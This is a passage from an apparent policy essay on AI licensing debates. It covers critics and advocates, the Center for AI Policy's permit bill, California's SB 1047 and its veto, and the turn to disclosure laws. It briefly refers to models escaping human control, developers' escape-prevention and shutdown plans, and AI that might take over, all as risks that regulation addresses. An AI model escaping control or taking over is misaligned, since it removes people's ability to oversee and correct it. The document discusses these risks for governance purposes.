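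Licensing could also restrain the companies that hold the models, because they would have to answer to an agency that can shut down their projects. Without licensing, a company with the same model answers mostly to its owners. Howard feared that companies would know far more than the governments overseeing them, but that is a reason to give governments better information and more expertise, and he supported building up the expertise.

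Howard proposed instead to give everyone the full models and trust that defenders would outnumber attackers. He based this on open-source software, where many people can examine the code and fix its flaws. The approach may work less well in biology, because a new pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop and distribute a vaccine. Howard's answer was to secure what an attacker needs to turn information into a weapon, such as laboratories and machines that print DNA. Guha and colleagues also suggested that controlling laboratories and raw materials might reduce the danger more than controlling models.

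Regulating how models are used does little about a model that escapes human control. Howard argued that governments should regulate use because a model only calculates numbers and cannot cause harm until someone uses it. But Anderljung and colleagues had already pointed out that a model can do damage before its release, and Lawfare warned that some of the most serious future risks might come from models that companies use internally.

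Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agreed with safety advocates in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that terrorists might use AI to build biological weapons or attack infrastructure. But she thought that trying to indefinitely prevent such capabilities from spreading would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging."

Toner distinguished between policies aimed at the most advanced models and those aimed at a fixed level of capability. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so a government can keep track of the few companies building them. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, gets cheaper after the first model achieves it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compared this to a world in which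 nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of it. In 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* used the same comparison to make the critics' case, arguing that even with a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium, enforcing limits on nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

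Toner proposed using the time between the first dangerous model and cheap imitations of it to prepare, for example by improving cybersecurity, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. She accepted short delays before developers release the weights of new models, because they leave more time to prepare. She said her argument did not cover policies aimed at the most advanced models, and that she was much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that might take over. Her criticism therefore applies less to a licence for only the few largest training runs, meant to prevent a loss of control, than to a permanent licence meant to stop terrorists.

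The fear that licences would restrict models to a few holders does not apply to disclosure laws such as SB 53, which lets anyone train a model and publish the weights. But a disclosure law does not reduce the power of existing holders, so it would not satisfy someone who shares Howard's fear of a few companies controlling the best models.

Several of the critics favoured disclosure from the start. Sixteen days after publishing their case against licensing, Narayanan and Kapoor called for compulsory transparency reports from AI companies. Howard wanted developers to explain how they had built their models, and companies to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure. In November 2023 the Stanford group summarised its work for policymakers in Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023). The summary opposed a single powerful AI regulator and recommended third-party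 audits and reports of harmful incidents, to inform the government without drastically increasing its capacity.

The laws of 2025 therefore resembled what the critics had wanted in 2023. Advocates may have conceded the argument, but Anderljung and colleagues had recommended similar measures alongside licensing in 2023, so advocates could also have reached the same laws just by dropping licensing.

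### Which safety advocates changed their minds

Some people close to the safety community had worried about centralised AI before. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of the community's members write, made a deliberately one-sided case against a single dominant AI project. But it conceded that such a project might be the best available option, because many competing developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

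In a discussion of the LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he did not think supporters of regulation had thought much about how regulatory capture could undermine efforts to prevent extinction. Anderljung and colleagues had considered capture and suggested ways to reduce it, but had not worked through the kind of scenario 1a3orn described, in which an agency created to prevent extinction makes it more likely.

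The clearest acknowledgement of the objection was Toner's *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (May 2025). She borrowed the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between "dynamism," which relies on experiment and competition, and "stasis," which relies on control and stability. Her examples of stasist thinking in the safety community included the "short-lived push in 2023" for licences and the long-unquestioned assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be safer. She singled out Howard as an outsider who took AI's potential power seriously but feared centralised control even more. She still regarded catastrophic misuse and loss of control as real dangers, but wrote that "if we handle them by massively concentrating power, we haven't succeeded."

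She recalled that for months in 2023, licensing was the standard recommendation among policy specialists concerned with existential risks. That August she helped organise two workshops on how a licensing regime could work, where the conclusion was that it was not feasible, at least at that time. In her experience, concentrated power became a common reason to doubt centralised solutions only fairly recently. She credited Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with promoting such ideas, and noted that he had circulated a draft essay on the subject from mid-2024.

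If Toner is right, practical difficulties weakened the case for licences first, and the concentration objection gained support among advocates afterwards. The objection may then have discouraged them from returning to licensing. Toner was recalling events two years later, however, and she had expected the workshops to reach that conclusion.

Other specialists' publications broadly fit her account. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), with Anderljung as senior author, emphasised the limits of controlling access to advanced AI. It argued that such control becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. It recommended adaptation as a complement to restrictions. This was close to Kapoor and Narayanan's point about enforcement. The paper appeared in May 2024, four months before the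 veto of SB 1047, so it is hard to explain as a reaction to the veto.

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, Kokotajlo argued that secrecy would increase the risks of losing control of AI and of a few people gaining too much power. Disclosure is an obvious remedy, so advocates who shared his concern had a reason to want transparency laws, whatever they thought of licences.

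In December 2024, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* The paper concluded that merging the West's leading AGI efforts would probably do more harm than good because of the risk of concentrated power, though it described this conclusion as very uncertain. Someone could agree and still support licensing, since an agency can license several competing companies.

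Forethought's work on coups also has mixed implications for licensing. Its researcher Rose Hadshar discussed coups and how AI weakens existing checks on power in ForeCast's *Checks, Balances, and Power Concentration (with Rose Hadshar and Nora Ammann)* (2025). A government has good reason to supervise an AI company closely if the company's leaders might use its models to seize power. But letting officials decide who may train the most powerful models would be dangerous if they work for a head of government who might do the same.

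Toner did not offer a complete programme to replace licensing, but she thought that transparency, whistleblower protection and third-party audits suited a dynamist approach. She valued open models for the same reason, though she thought developers should face some precautionary delay before openly releasing the most advanced ones.

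## The Center for AI Policy's permit bill

The licensing plans that critics attacked in 2023 were mostly outlines. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework was one page long. On 9 April 2024 the Center for AI Policy announced the full text of a licensing bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued in its *Release* (2024) that private companies lack the incentives to deal fully with the risk, and that the government must be ready to intervene quickly in an emergency.

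Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and takes the risk of extinction seriously, went through the bill clause by clause in *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2024).

### The agency and its tiers

The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the president would nominate and the Senate confirm. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a leading AI company in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. The agency could hire faster than most agencies and pay 150% of normal base pay in many posts. These provisions address the worries about regulatory capture and incompetence that senators had raised in May 2023, but they conflict slightly, because barring recent employees of leading AI companies would exclude many of the people best able to judge a frontier model from senior posts.

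The agency would sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Level of concern | Systems covered | Developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | None |
| Medium | At least 10^24 FLOP, but outside the higher tiers | Register the training plan and test every month |
| High | Any capability that could pose a major security risk, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
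| Extremely high | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment requirements that the agency would write within 30 months |

The 10^24 threshold was a hundredth of the one in Biden's executive order, and Mowshowitz thought it too low. A developer training a system above it would have to tell the agency who was training the system, where, for what purpose, and the maximum computing power they would use. If the system scored 80% on any specified benchmark in a monthly test, it would count as high-concern, and the developer would have to stop training and report it.

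For the top tier, the agency would have to consider factors such as whether the developer had mathematical proof that the system was robustly aligned, meaning that it would reliably act as intended. Nobody could provide such proof in 2024, so Mowshowitz read the tier as a ban for the time being, with the agency deciding where the tier began.

### Holt applies for four permits

If Holt, the imaginary developer with ambiguous biological results, had built its model under this law, it would have needed permits from the start. A model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have been at or near the frontier in 2024.

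Holt first applies for a hardware permit for the chips in its new data centre. The agency scores Holt's plans for checking customers' identities, keeping out hackers and preventing physical theft. The permit covers only those chips, and if Holt substantially expands the cluster in the autumn, it has to apply again.

For the training permit, Holt states the greatest capabilities it intends the model to have, explains why they would be safe and offers a theory of how they will develop during the run. It also commits to a computing budget and a schedule, and describes how it would stop the model from escaping. If Holt predicts only modest progress in virology and the model is far better than that a third of the way through the run, Holt must carry out the plan it filed for surprises, which may mean halting the run and telling the government. Holt needs a new permit to add a feature it did not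 list, though Mowshowitz could not tell what would count as a feature.

Holt needs a third permit to possess the finished weights, even if it never releases the model. For this permit, the agency considers how dangerous the weights are, how well Holt protects them and whether the company will share them only with other permit holders. The requirement covers the gap that Anderljung and colleagues had found in licensing only a model's release.

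The deployment permit covers the final version of the model and a specified set of users. Holt submits evidence that the model is robustly aligned, along with plans for monitoring it and shutting it down. The model's biological results matter most at this stage, because officials must weigh whether it could help someone make a weapon. If the permit covers 500 vetted researchers, Holt would have to apply again before selling to the public.

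Three randomly chosen human judges, called "AI Judges" in the bill, decide each application with help from private technical evaluators. They can approve it, refuse it, ask for revisions or attach conditions such as an outside audit. They have 60 days to decide, although the bill allows for the agency falling behind. Holt's rival launches in six weeks. Four consecutive applications that each took the full 60 days would take about eight months.

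If the judges refuse the permit, Holt can go to an appeals board and then to court. Training a model despite a refusal is a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for one is only a misdemeanour, and Mowshowitz pointed out that this creates a strange incentive.

### What the scores would measure

The bill listed factors to consider but set no passing score. It left the agency to write the scoring rules and update them at least once a year, so a developer could spend heavily on training without knowing what it would need to show afterward.

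Several factors concern the applicant more than the plan. The judges would consider the applicant's demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to do what it promised. Holt has trained earlier models, made forecasts that came true, and has $2 billion in revenue. A start-up without that record or revenue would score lower even if it copied Holt's safety plan word for word. Reputation could also hurt Holt if its founder had quarrelled with the White House and the judges wanted a reason to refuse a permit. Mowshowitz thought the wording could be a prelude to denying Elon Musk a permit, or to excluding newcomers generally.

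There is a decent argument for these factors. A safety plan is worth little if the company won't carry it out, and a company that has hidden bad test results before deserves less trust. Mowshowitz also thought that lawyers would get around any fixed list of requirements. Rules designed to guard against the least trustworthy developer would need to be much stricter for everybody. But he was uncomfortable with how much trust the bill placed in officials, and wanted more of the factors turned into definite requirements. Random panels make it harder to rig a particular case, but every panel would apply the same vague factors.

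The bill would also have made it easier for the agency to tighten its rules than to loosen them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the review, *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, called this a one-way ratchet. A court could set aside a stricter rule only on clear and convincing evidence that the agency had exceeded its authority, or that removing the rule would not pose major security risks. If Congress disapproved a rule, the agency could issue a similar one after changing a single important threshold or penalty by 20%. Mowshowitz defended much of the bill's unusual drafting but wanted that last provision removed.

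Models with published weights would have had trouble meeting the bill's deployment criteria. The bill told officials to weigh the benefits of open development and make no automatic decisions, but a developer that has published its weights can't trace users, control later modifications or shut the model down. By Mowshowitz's count, such a model would fail five of the eight criteria. He approved of this because he thought high-concern weights should stay private. Howard feared a world in which only a few organisations held the full models, so for him this would have been the worst part of the bill.

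### "Prior restraint" and other charges

Mowshowitz concluded that the bill was "a serious, thoughtful model bill." He supported permits, hardware monitoring and whistleblower protection. He also supported strict liability, but at a lower price than the bill set. He was less sure about the agency's broad discretion and the president's emergency powers, which included seizing model weights and ordering a general moratorium, but he did not know of a better alternative.

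Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill "an outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint." A prior restraint stops speech before publication, and American courts are far less willing to allow that than punishment afterwards. Mowshowitz quoted Duffield mainly to complain that critics like him object to every bill in the same terms. That complaint may be fair to Cato, but it doesn't settle whether the bill is constitutional, which depends on whether training or releasing a model counts as speech. A court might protect algorithms but not weights, and much of the permit system could then survive.

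The drafters had expected some losses in court. They included a clause asking judges to amend any unconstitutional part rather than strike it out, so that it would still reduce security risks as far as possible. Mowshowitz liked the idea but was unsure whether the law allows it.

Duffield's colleague David Inserra made a broader free-speech argument against AI regulation that July in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (Inserra, 2024), which criticized the Blumenthal–Hawley framework among other proposals. He argued that people who dislike one chatbot's restrictions can easily switch to another, so competition protects expression as long as newcomers can enter the market. This argument is stronger against rules on misinformation than against the Center's bill, because Inserra himself thought companies should stop their models from giving instructions for biological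 weapons, and preventing such harm was among the bill's main purposes.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticized the bill, which had no sponsor in Congress, in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He objected that it would cover even weather forecasting, make open-source projects track their users, and let the administrator shut down the frontier industry for six months without the president's involvement. He also said the bill would criminalize buying or giving away a single registered chip without the right form, and would fund the agency from its own fines and fees, which would encourage it to impose them.

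Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, replied that the bill exempted weather forecasting and that emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. If Mowshowitz read the text correctly, both he and his critic overstated their case on weather forecasting, which the bill listed among the uses that would qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages. Green-Lowe also wrote that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but neither point shows that these projects could avoid tracking users.

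Some readers who shared the Center's aims also doubted the bill. The LessWrong commenter who described the ratchet counted at least 50 measures new to federal legislation and thought trying so many at once would do more harm than good. Another commenter defended the Center for having a serious bill ready in case a disaster changed what Congress would accept.

### One permit left in 2025

A year later the Center replaced the bill with the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which kept one of the four permits. Before deploying a frontier system, a developer would need independent auditors to certify that its safeguards were sufficient to prevent a catastrophe (Center for AI Policy, 2025). A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

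The Center's description of the new bill does not include the separate permits for training a model and possessing its weights, or the monthly testing. Minimum standards for security and customer checks at data centres replaced the hardware permit. A spending threshold replaced the threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and developers that spent less than $1 billion on training were exempt. If Holt had spent $700 million, it could have released its model without applying to anyone. The bill kept civil liability, hardware monitoring and emergency powers, with compensation for innocent parties.

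These changes largely met the complaint about costs, because hardly any newcomer spends $1 billion on training. They did less to limit officials' discretion, since officials could still ask for more after a favourable audit. Green-Lowe gave a political reason for the revision, describing it as friendlier to Republicans, with more reliance on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. He did not say that the first bill had given officials too much power.

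The Center for AI Policy had not given up on licensing either. It called the new bill "something like the minimum set of policies" needed for a reasonable chance of survival. For congressional offices that found the bill too ambitious, it offered three "bite-sized" alternatives, on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for frontier models.

### How the Center lost its funding

The Center had started with money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and We're Hiring* told prospective supporters that the Center would talk openly with policymakers about extinction. In the spring of 2025, Green-Lowe asked the public for money because traditional donors had declined to keep funding the Center, and warned that it would close within 30 days without new funding. The Center had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and had never employed more than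 ten people full-time. Three offices had accepted its changes to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed.

The appeal didn't raise enough. The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. To restart, it would have needed about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

Green-Lowe gave his explanation in a series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He argued that the funders of AI safety work judged most governance grants informally, without written criteria. He said they told him other organisations were more cost-effective without saying what they were measuring. He also thought they had inferred too much from a co-founder's loss of interest in the project. Before publishing the last post, he sent a draft to the five largest institutional donors. Several people corrected details, but he thought none of the corrections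 affected his main point.

More broadly, he complained that AI governance employed at least three researchers for every advocate. As a result, good ideas became "orphaned", meaning that someone proposed them in a paper but nobody drafted the legal text or took it to a decision-maker. He listed eleven such ideas, including government monitoring of large computing clusters, compulsory insurance for AI developers and a crisis hotline with China. He argued that drafting exposes problems that research misses. For example, congressional staff kept asking which department would house the Center's proposed agency, and the obvious candidate, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, turned out not to want an enforcement role.

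When a reader asked whether transparency requirements were also neglected, Green-Lowe said they were less so and named three bills already introduced in Congress. Legislators were backing these requirements while the Center's permit system still depended on a group that was running out of money.

One commenter on the appeal doubted that the funders were to blame and warned small donors about adverse selection. If every major funder has turned an organisation down, the commenter argued, there is often a good reason, and funders seldom publish it. Another commenter guessed that institutions were too timid about political work, and gave $10,000 after thinking about it overnight.

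The most useful reply came from a former employee, who set out to defend the Center and ended up partly agreeing with its critics. After talking to people who knew the funders, the employee gave more weight to the Center's own mistakes. It had hired too fast, lacked technical expertise and disagreed internally about direction, and two founding members had left early. The employee still thought funders held advocacy to too high a standard because they feared a clumsy campaign would make AI safety a partisan issue or crowd out better advocates. At least one funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had backed the Center more than once. The employee reported no objections to licensing itself.

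The same employee knew of no other advocacy group that was still drafting federal legislation as strong as the Center's.

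## California's SB 1047 and its veto

The Center for AI Policy's permit bill had no sponsor in Congress, but other safety groups already had a bill moving through the California legislature. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. He amended it repeatedly, and the version the legislature passed in late August was much milder than the original. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

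Three organisations sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbies on catastrophic AI risk and is linked to the Center for AI Safety, which the researcher Dan Hendrycks founded. Encode Justice is a youth movement started by teenagers. Economic Security California Action is a progressive group with broader interests. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the group contributed the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who could not afford to train models. Alexander supported the bill and drew on anonymous sources among its other supporters.

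### The version of February 2024

The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP and any others likely to perform about as well. It was meant to prevent "critical harms": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same amount of damage from a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it; and threats of similar severity. A model had a "hazardous capability" if it made one of these harms significantly easier to cause.

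Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination." To make one, it had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the finished model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, even after outside experts had modified it. A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and was then exempt from most of the other duties.

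A developer that could not make the determination had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy in its possession, and write a safety protocol that met any further criteria the Division set. It could not start training if there was still an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, would use a hazardous capability to cause a critical harm.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described the rest of the bill as it stood in March. The bill included a similar bar on release. It gave developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the Division and prohibited them from punishing employees who told the attorney general about violations. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If there was actual harm or an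 imminent threat, a court could also order the developer to delete the model.

### The spring amendments

In April Wiener renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) called for "reasonable assurance" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, and specified that this did not mean practical certainty. It also excluded any model whose computing power cost $100 million or less, and limited the shutdown duty to copies that the original developer or a data-centre operator held.

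Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption and gave every covered developer the same duties. Its analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which complained of a "perpetual catch-22" in which developers had to train a model to find out whether it qualified, but could not train it until they knew. The Chamber overstated the problem, since a developer without the exemption could still train its model under the full safeguards. But the committee agreed that it was confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that did not exist yet.

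The committee's amendments also removed the ban on training and strengthened the ban on release. Under the earlier text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee thought this wording might only require them to try not to release such a model, and the amended text prohibited its release. From January 2028, a developer would also need a certificate of compliance from an independent auditor before releasing a covered model, and the Frontier Model Division would decide which auditors could issue one. A new five-member Board of Frontier Models would supervise the Division.

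### The August amendments

By mid-August Wiener had agreed to remove the Division from the bill. Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained the changes on the group's behalf in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The Government Operations Agency, an existing body, would take over the Division's main tasks of updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The Board would remain, with nine members, and would have to approve what the agency wrote.

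Calvin said the Division was removed because some stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead." He did not mention regulatory capture or concentrated power. Under the earlier version of the bill, developers would have sent their safety protocols and audit reports to the Division. The amended version instead required them to publish redacted copies and show the attorney general the full versions on request. About six weeks before the veto, the sponsors had therefore accepted public disclosure as a partial substitute for a specialist regulator.

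Other changes narrowed the bill's penalties. Developers would no longer risk perjury charges, and would pay civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care," the usual standard in American negligence law. Wiener also dropped a rule requiring developers and data centres to publish uniform prices and barring them from anticompetitive discrimination between customers. It was one of the few provisions aimed directly at large companies' market power, but according to Calvin, start-ups and larger firms had both objected to it.

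Wiener said the amendments had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders," as Campus Technology reported in *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

| | February–March | Late June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of computing | As in June |
| What the developer must show or do | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | Give reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | Take reasonable care |
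| Bar on risky training | Yes | No | No |
| Bar on risky release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | Where appropriate | Certificate before release, from 2028 | Yearly, from 2026 |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | Existing agency and a nine-member board |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost, then 30% | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | As in June, but only for harm or an imminent threat |

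Holt, the imaginary developer, would still have had many duties under the final bill. Before training, Holt would have to secure the model, build the ability to shut it down and publish its safety protocol. Before release, it would have to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It would have 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of such a harm, including a theft of the weights, even if nobody had been hurt. If Holt had spent $700 million on computing power and broke the law in a way that caused harm, it could owe up to $70 million for a first violation and $210 million for a later one.

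The final text would have protected whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. It would have protected workers who reported a dangerous model to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and their employer had broken no law. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who could train a covered model and be able to shut down the machines those customers were using.

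### Whether it was a licensing bill

No version of SB 1047 required a state permit. Opponents called it a licensing bill, but the Assembly committee denied in its analysis that it would create "a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI." Some versions came closer to licensing than others.

MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* described the original bill as a regime to certify models. Under the February version, a developer had to meet a demanding safety standard before training a model or else take on many further duties, and it had to submit a sworn explanation to a state office. That office could add requirements to the safety protocol and charge fees. But the developer made the safety determination itself and did not need the office's approval to begin training. The courts would handle false certificates.

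The June version came closest to licensing, because from 2028 developers would have needed an auditor's certificate to release a covered model. The committee added this requirement in the same document where it denied that the bill was a licensing scheme. The denial was strictly correct, since a private auditor is not a government body, but the state would have controlled who could grant approval. The auditor would have checked compliance with a section that prohibited unreasonable risk, so it could hardly have avoided judging whether Holt's ambiguous biological results were acceptable. Holt would have had to wait for that judgment while its rival prepared to launch. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill included a similar audit, followed by a government permit.

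The final text of SB 1047 replaced the certificate with a yearly audit, so a developer no longer needed anyone else's approval to release a model. The developer would decide for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and could send the attorney general its signed statement of compliance up to 30 days after the release. An attorney general who disagreed could ask a judge to stop the release, but would have to persuade the judge that the release threatened irreparable injury.

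The version Newsom vetoed would have imposed a duty of care, backed by audits, disclosure and lawsuits, rather than a licensing requirement. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, argued that most of this duty already existed, because the common law requires developers to take reasonable care. The bill would have spelled out what reasonable care involved and let the state sue companies that refused to test.

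The charge that the bill amounted to licensing still pointed to a real difficulty. The bill made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but Holt would have had no official way to find out beforehand whether a release was legal. A licensing system would at least have settled that question. Critics of the audits made a related complaint, that the bill would base liability on best practices that did not exist yet. A nervous company might have held back a harmless model for fear of a lawsuit, while a confident one might have released a dangerous model that the attorney general might have heard about too late.

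### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. Hendrycks, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, was also xAI's safety adviser. Anthropic hesitated over an earlier version and became more favourable after Wiener adopted some of its suggestions. Alexander counts Anthropic as a supporter, but the sponsors wrote only that the company believed the bill was "good on balance."

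OpenAI opposed the bill even though it required no licence and Altman had asked the U.S. Senate for a licensing agency fifteen months earlier. The company may have had reasons to want only federal rules, but Congress was not close to passing any.

Trade associations opposing the bill included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned loudly against it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the U.S. House, also opposed it. Supporters included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, and several unions, among them the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Some of these supporters cared more about jobs, or about AI copying actors' voices, than about catastrophes. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe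 and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

Many opponents said the bill was an attempt at regulatory capture by the big AI companies. Alexander thought that opposition from three of the biggest proved these critics "exactly wrong." The companies' opposition is good evidence that those three had not designed the bill to protect themselves, but weaker evidence of how it would have affected their smaller rivals.

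The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would entrench incumbents by treating existing large models, and models built on them, more favourably than new ones. This argument had some merit while most duties did not apply to "derivative" models, meaning modified or copied versions of existing ones. The June amendments weakened it by making developers responsible for the derivatives they controlled. The $100 million threshold also exempted most newcomers.

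Alexander also looked at share prices. Prediction markets had given the bill about a one-in-three chance of becoming law, so if investors expected it to damage the industry, AI stocks should have jumped after the veto. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq. This suggests investors did not expect much harm to large companies. It is weaker evidence about start-ups, which have no listed shares, although Alexander pointed out that Nvidia sells them chips.

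### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models for regulation by their cost and the computation used to train them. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also complained that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to large models even when they performed "the most basic functions."

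These two complaints call for opposite changes. The bill should have covered more if small models are dangerous, and less if large models often do harmless work. Wiener said the governor had criticized the bill in his veto message both for not going far enough and for going too far, and that he would have welcomed the criticism while he could still amend the bill.

Newsom's two complaints were different from the concentration objection, which would have been stronger if the bill had extended the same duties to smaller models. He did not mention regulatory capture, barriers to newcomers or an agency with too much discretion. Some critics of licensing shared his worry about curtailing innovation, but so did the large companies that opposed the bill. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

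Newsom's interest in how people use AI was closer to the critics' position, since Howard had also wanted governments to regulate uses. But rules about use do little to prevent the disasters the bill listed. Alexander argued that if a terrorist group adapts a Meta model to build a weapon, California cannot expect the group to follow its regulations. Mowshowitz made the same point in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* about restrictions that nobody can enforce on users.

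Regulating uses of AI could also give officials power over far more businesses. The policy writer Dean Ball welcomed the veto, but in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* he warned against this approach, which Newsom seemed to prefer. He thought lawmakers would define "high-stakes" uses so broadly that companies would have to file paperwork for almost anything valuable they did with AI.

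Newsom's objection to regulating models by size was stronger. The Assembly committee had conceded in June that a model trained on 10^25 FLOP might one day be dangerous and that one trained on 10^26 might be harmless. The bill would therefore have let the state change the computing threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million minimum, which would have risen only with inflation. As computing got cheaper, equally dangerous models could have cost less than that minimum and escaped regulation. The legislature could have closed this gap only by regulating smaller developers, which would have lent some support to the concentration objection.

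Alexander didn't believe the stated reason for the veto, because he doubted that anyone wanted to reject SB 1047 for being too lenient on small models. He suspected that Newsom had listened to wealthy allies, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall campaign in 2021. Alexander offered no direct evidence that Conway's lobbying decided the matter, and admitted he did not fully understand why Conway opposed the bill.

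### What supporters said they would do next

Wiener and the sponsors responded the same day in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Wiener said that companies' voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public." He hoped to work in the next session with the expert group Newsom was convening to advise on AI rules. Calvin promised to keep "advocating fiercely for AI safety in California," and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said the veto would not stop his organisation. The sponsors committed to a "strong AI safety law" but did not say what it should contain.

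None of the advocates who issued statements on the day of the veto conceded that the bill would have concentrated power or suggested that disclosure alone would be enough. This does not rule out a change of mind, since advocates seldom announce one so soon after losing. But they had already given up the Frontier Model Division, the auditor's certificate and much of the penalty scheme while they still expected to win, citing practicality and the need to win over opponents.

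Other supporters argued about whom to work with next. Rob Wiblin, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" behind a much larger bill that would also cover unions' and actors' concerns, disinformation and AI ethics. Some supporters warned the technology companies that they had rejected the mildest deal they would ever be offered.

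Ball urged the safety movement not to do this. He proposed breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces and asked whether there should be audits of frontier models, whistleblower protections for lab employees, or transparency requirements. He thought serious work on any one of these would produce something sensible. Transparency and whistleblower protections later formed the core of SB 53.

Alexander was sceptical of the offer. He wrote that supporters had already watered down SB 1047, and that the big technology companies had ignored the concessions and misrepresented the bill. He wanted Ball to show that some opponents would accept a slightly weaker version. He also wrote that the fight had made some socialist writers friendlier to people worried about extinction, because it showed that those people would stand up to large technology companies. He was willing to work with whichever side offered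 more, and expected a policy victory in one of the next three years.

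## Disclosure and whistleblower proposals after the veto

Sixteen days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an opponent of the bill and one of its supporters jointly proposed that AI companies tell the public much more about what they were building. By the following July, the AI company Anthropic and a group of experts convened by Newsom had made similar proposals. None of the proposals called for licensing. Researchers had started working out what companies should report, and to whom, before the veto. Some of them had also written *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper that treated licensing as the strictest of several tools.

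### Two papers from before the veto

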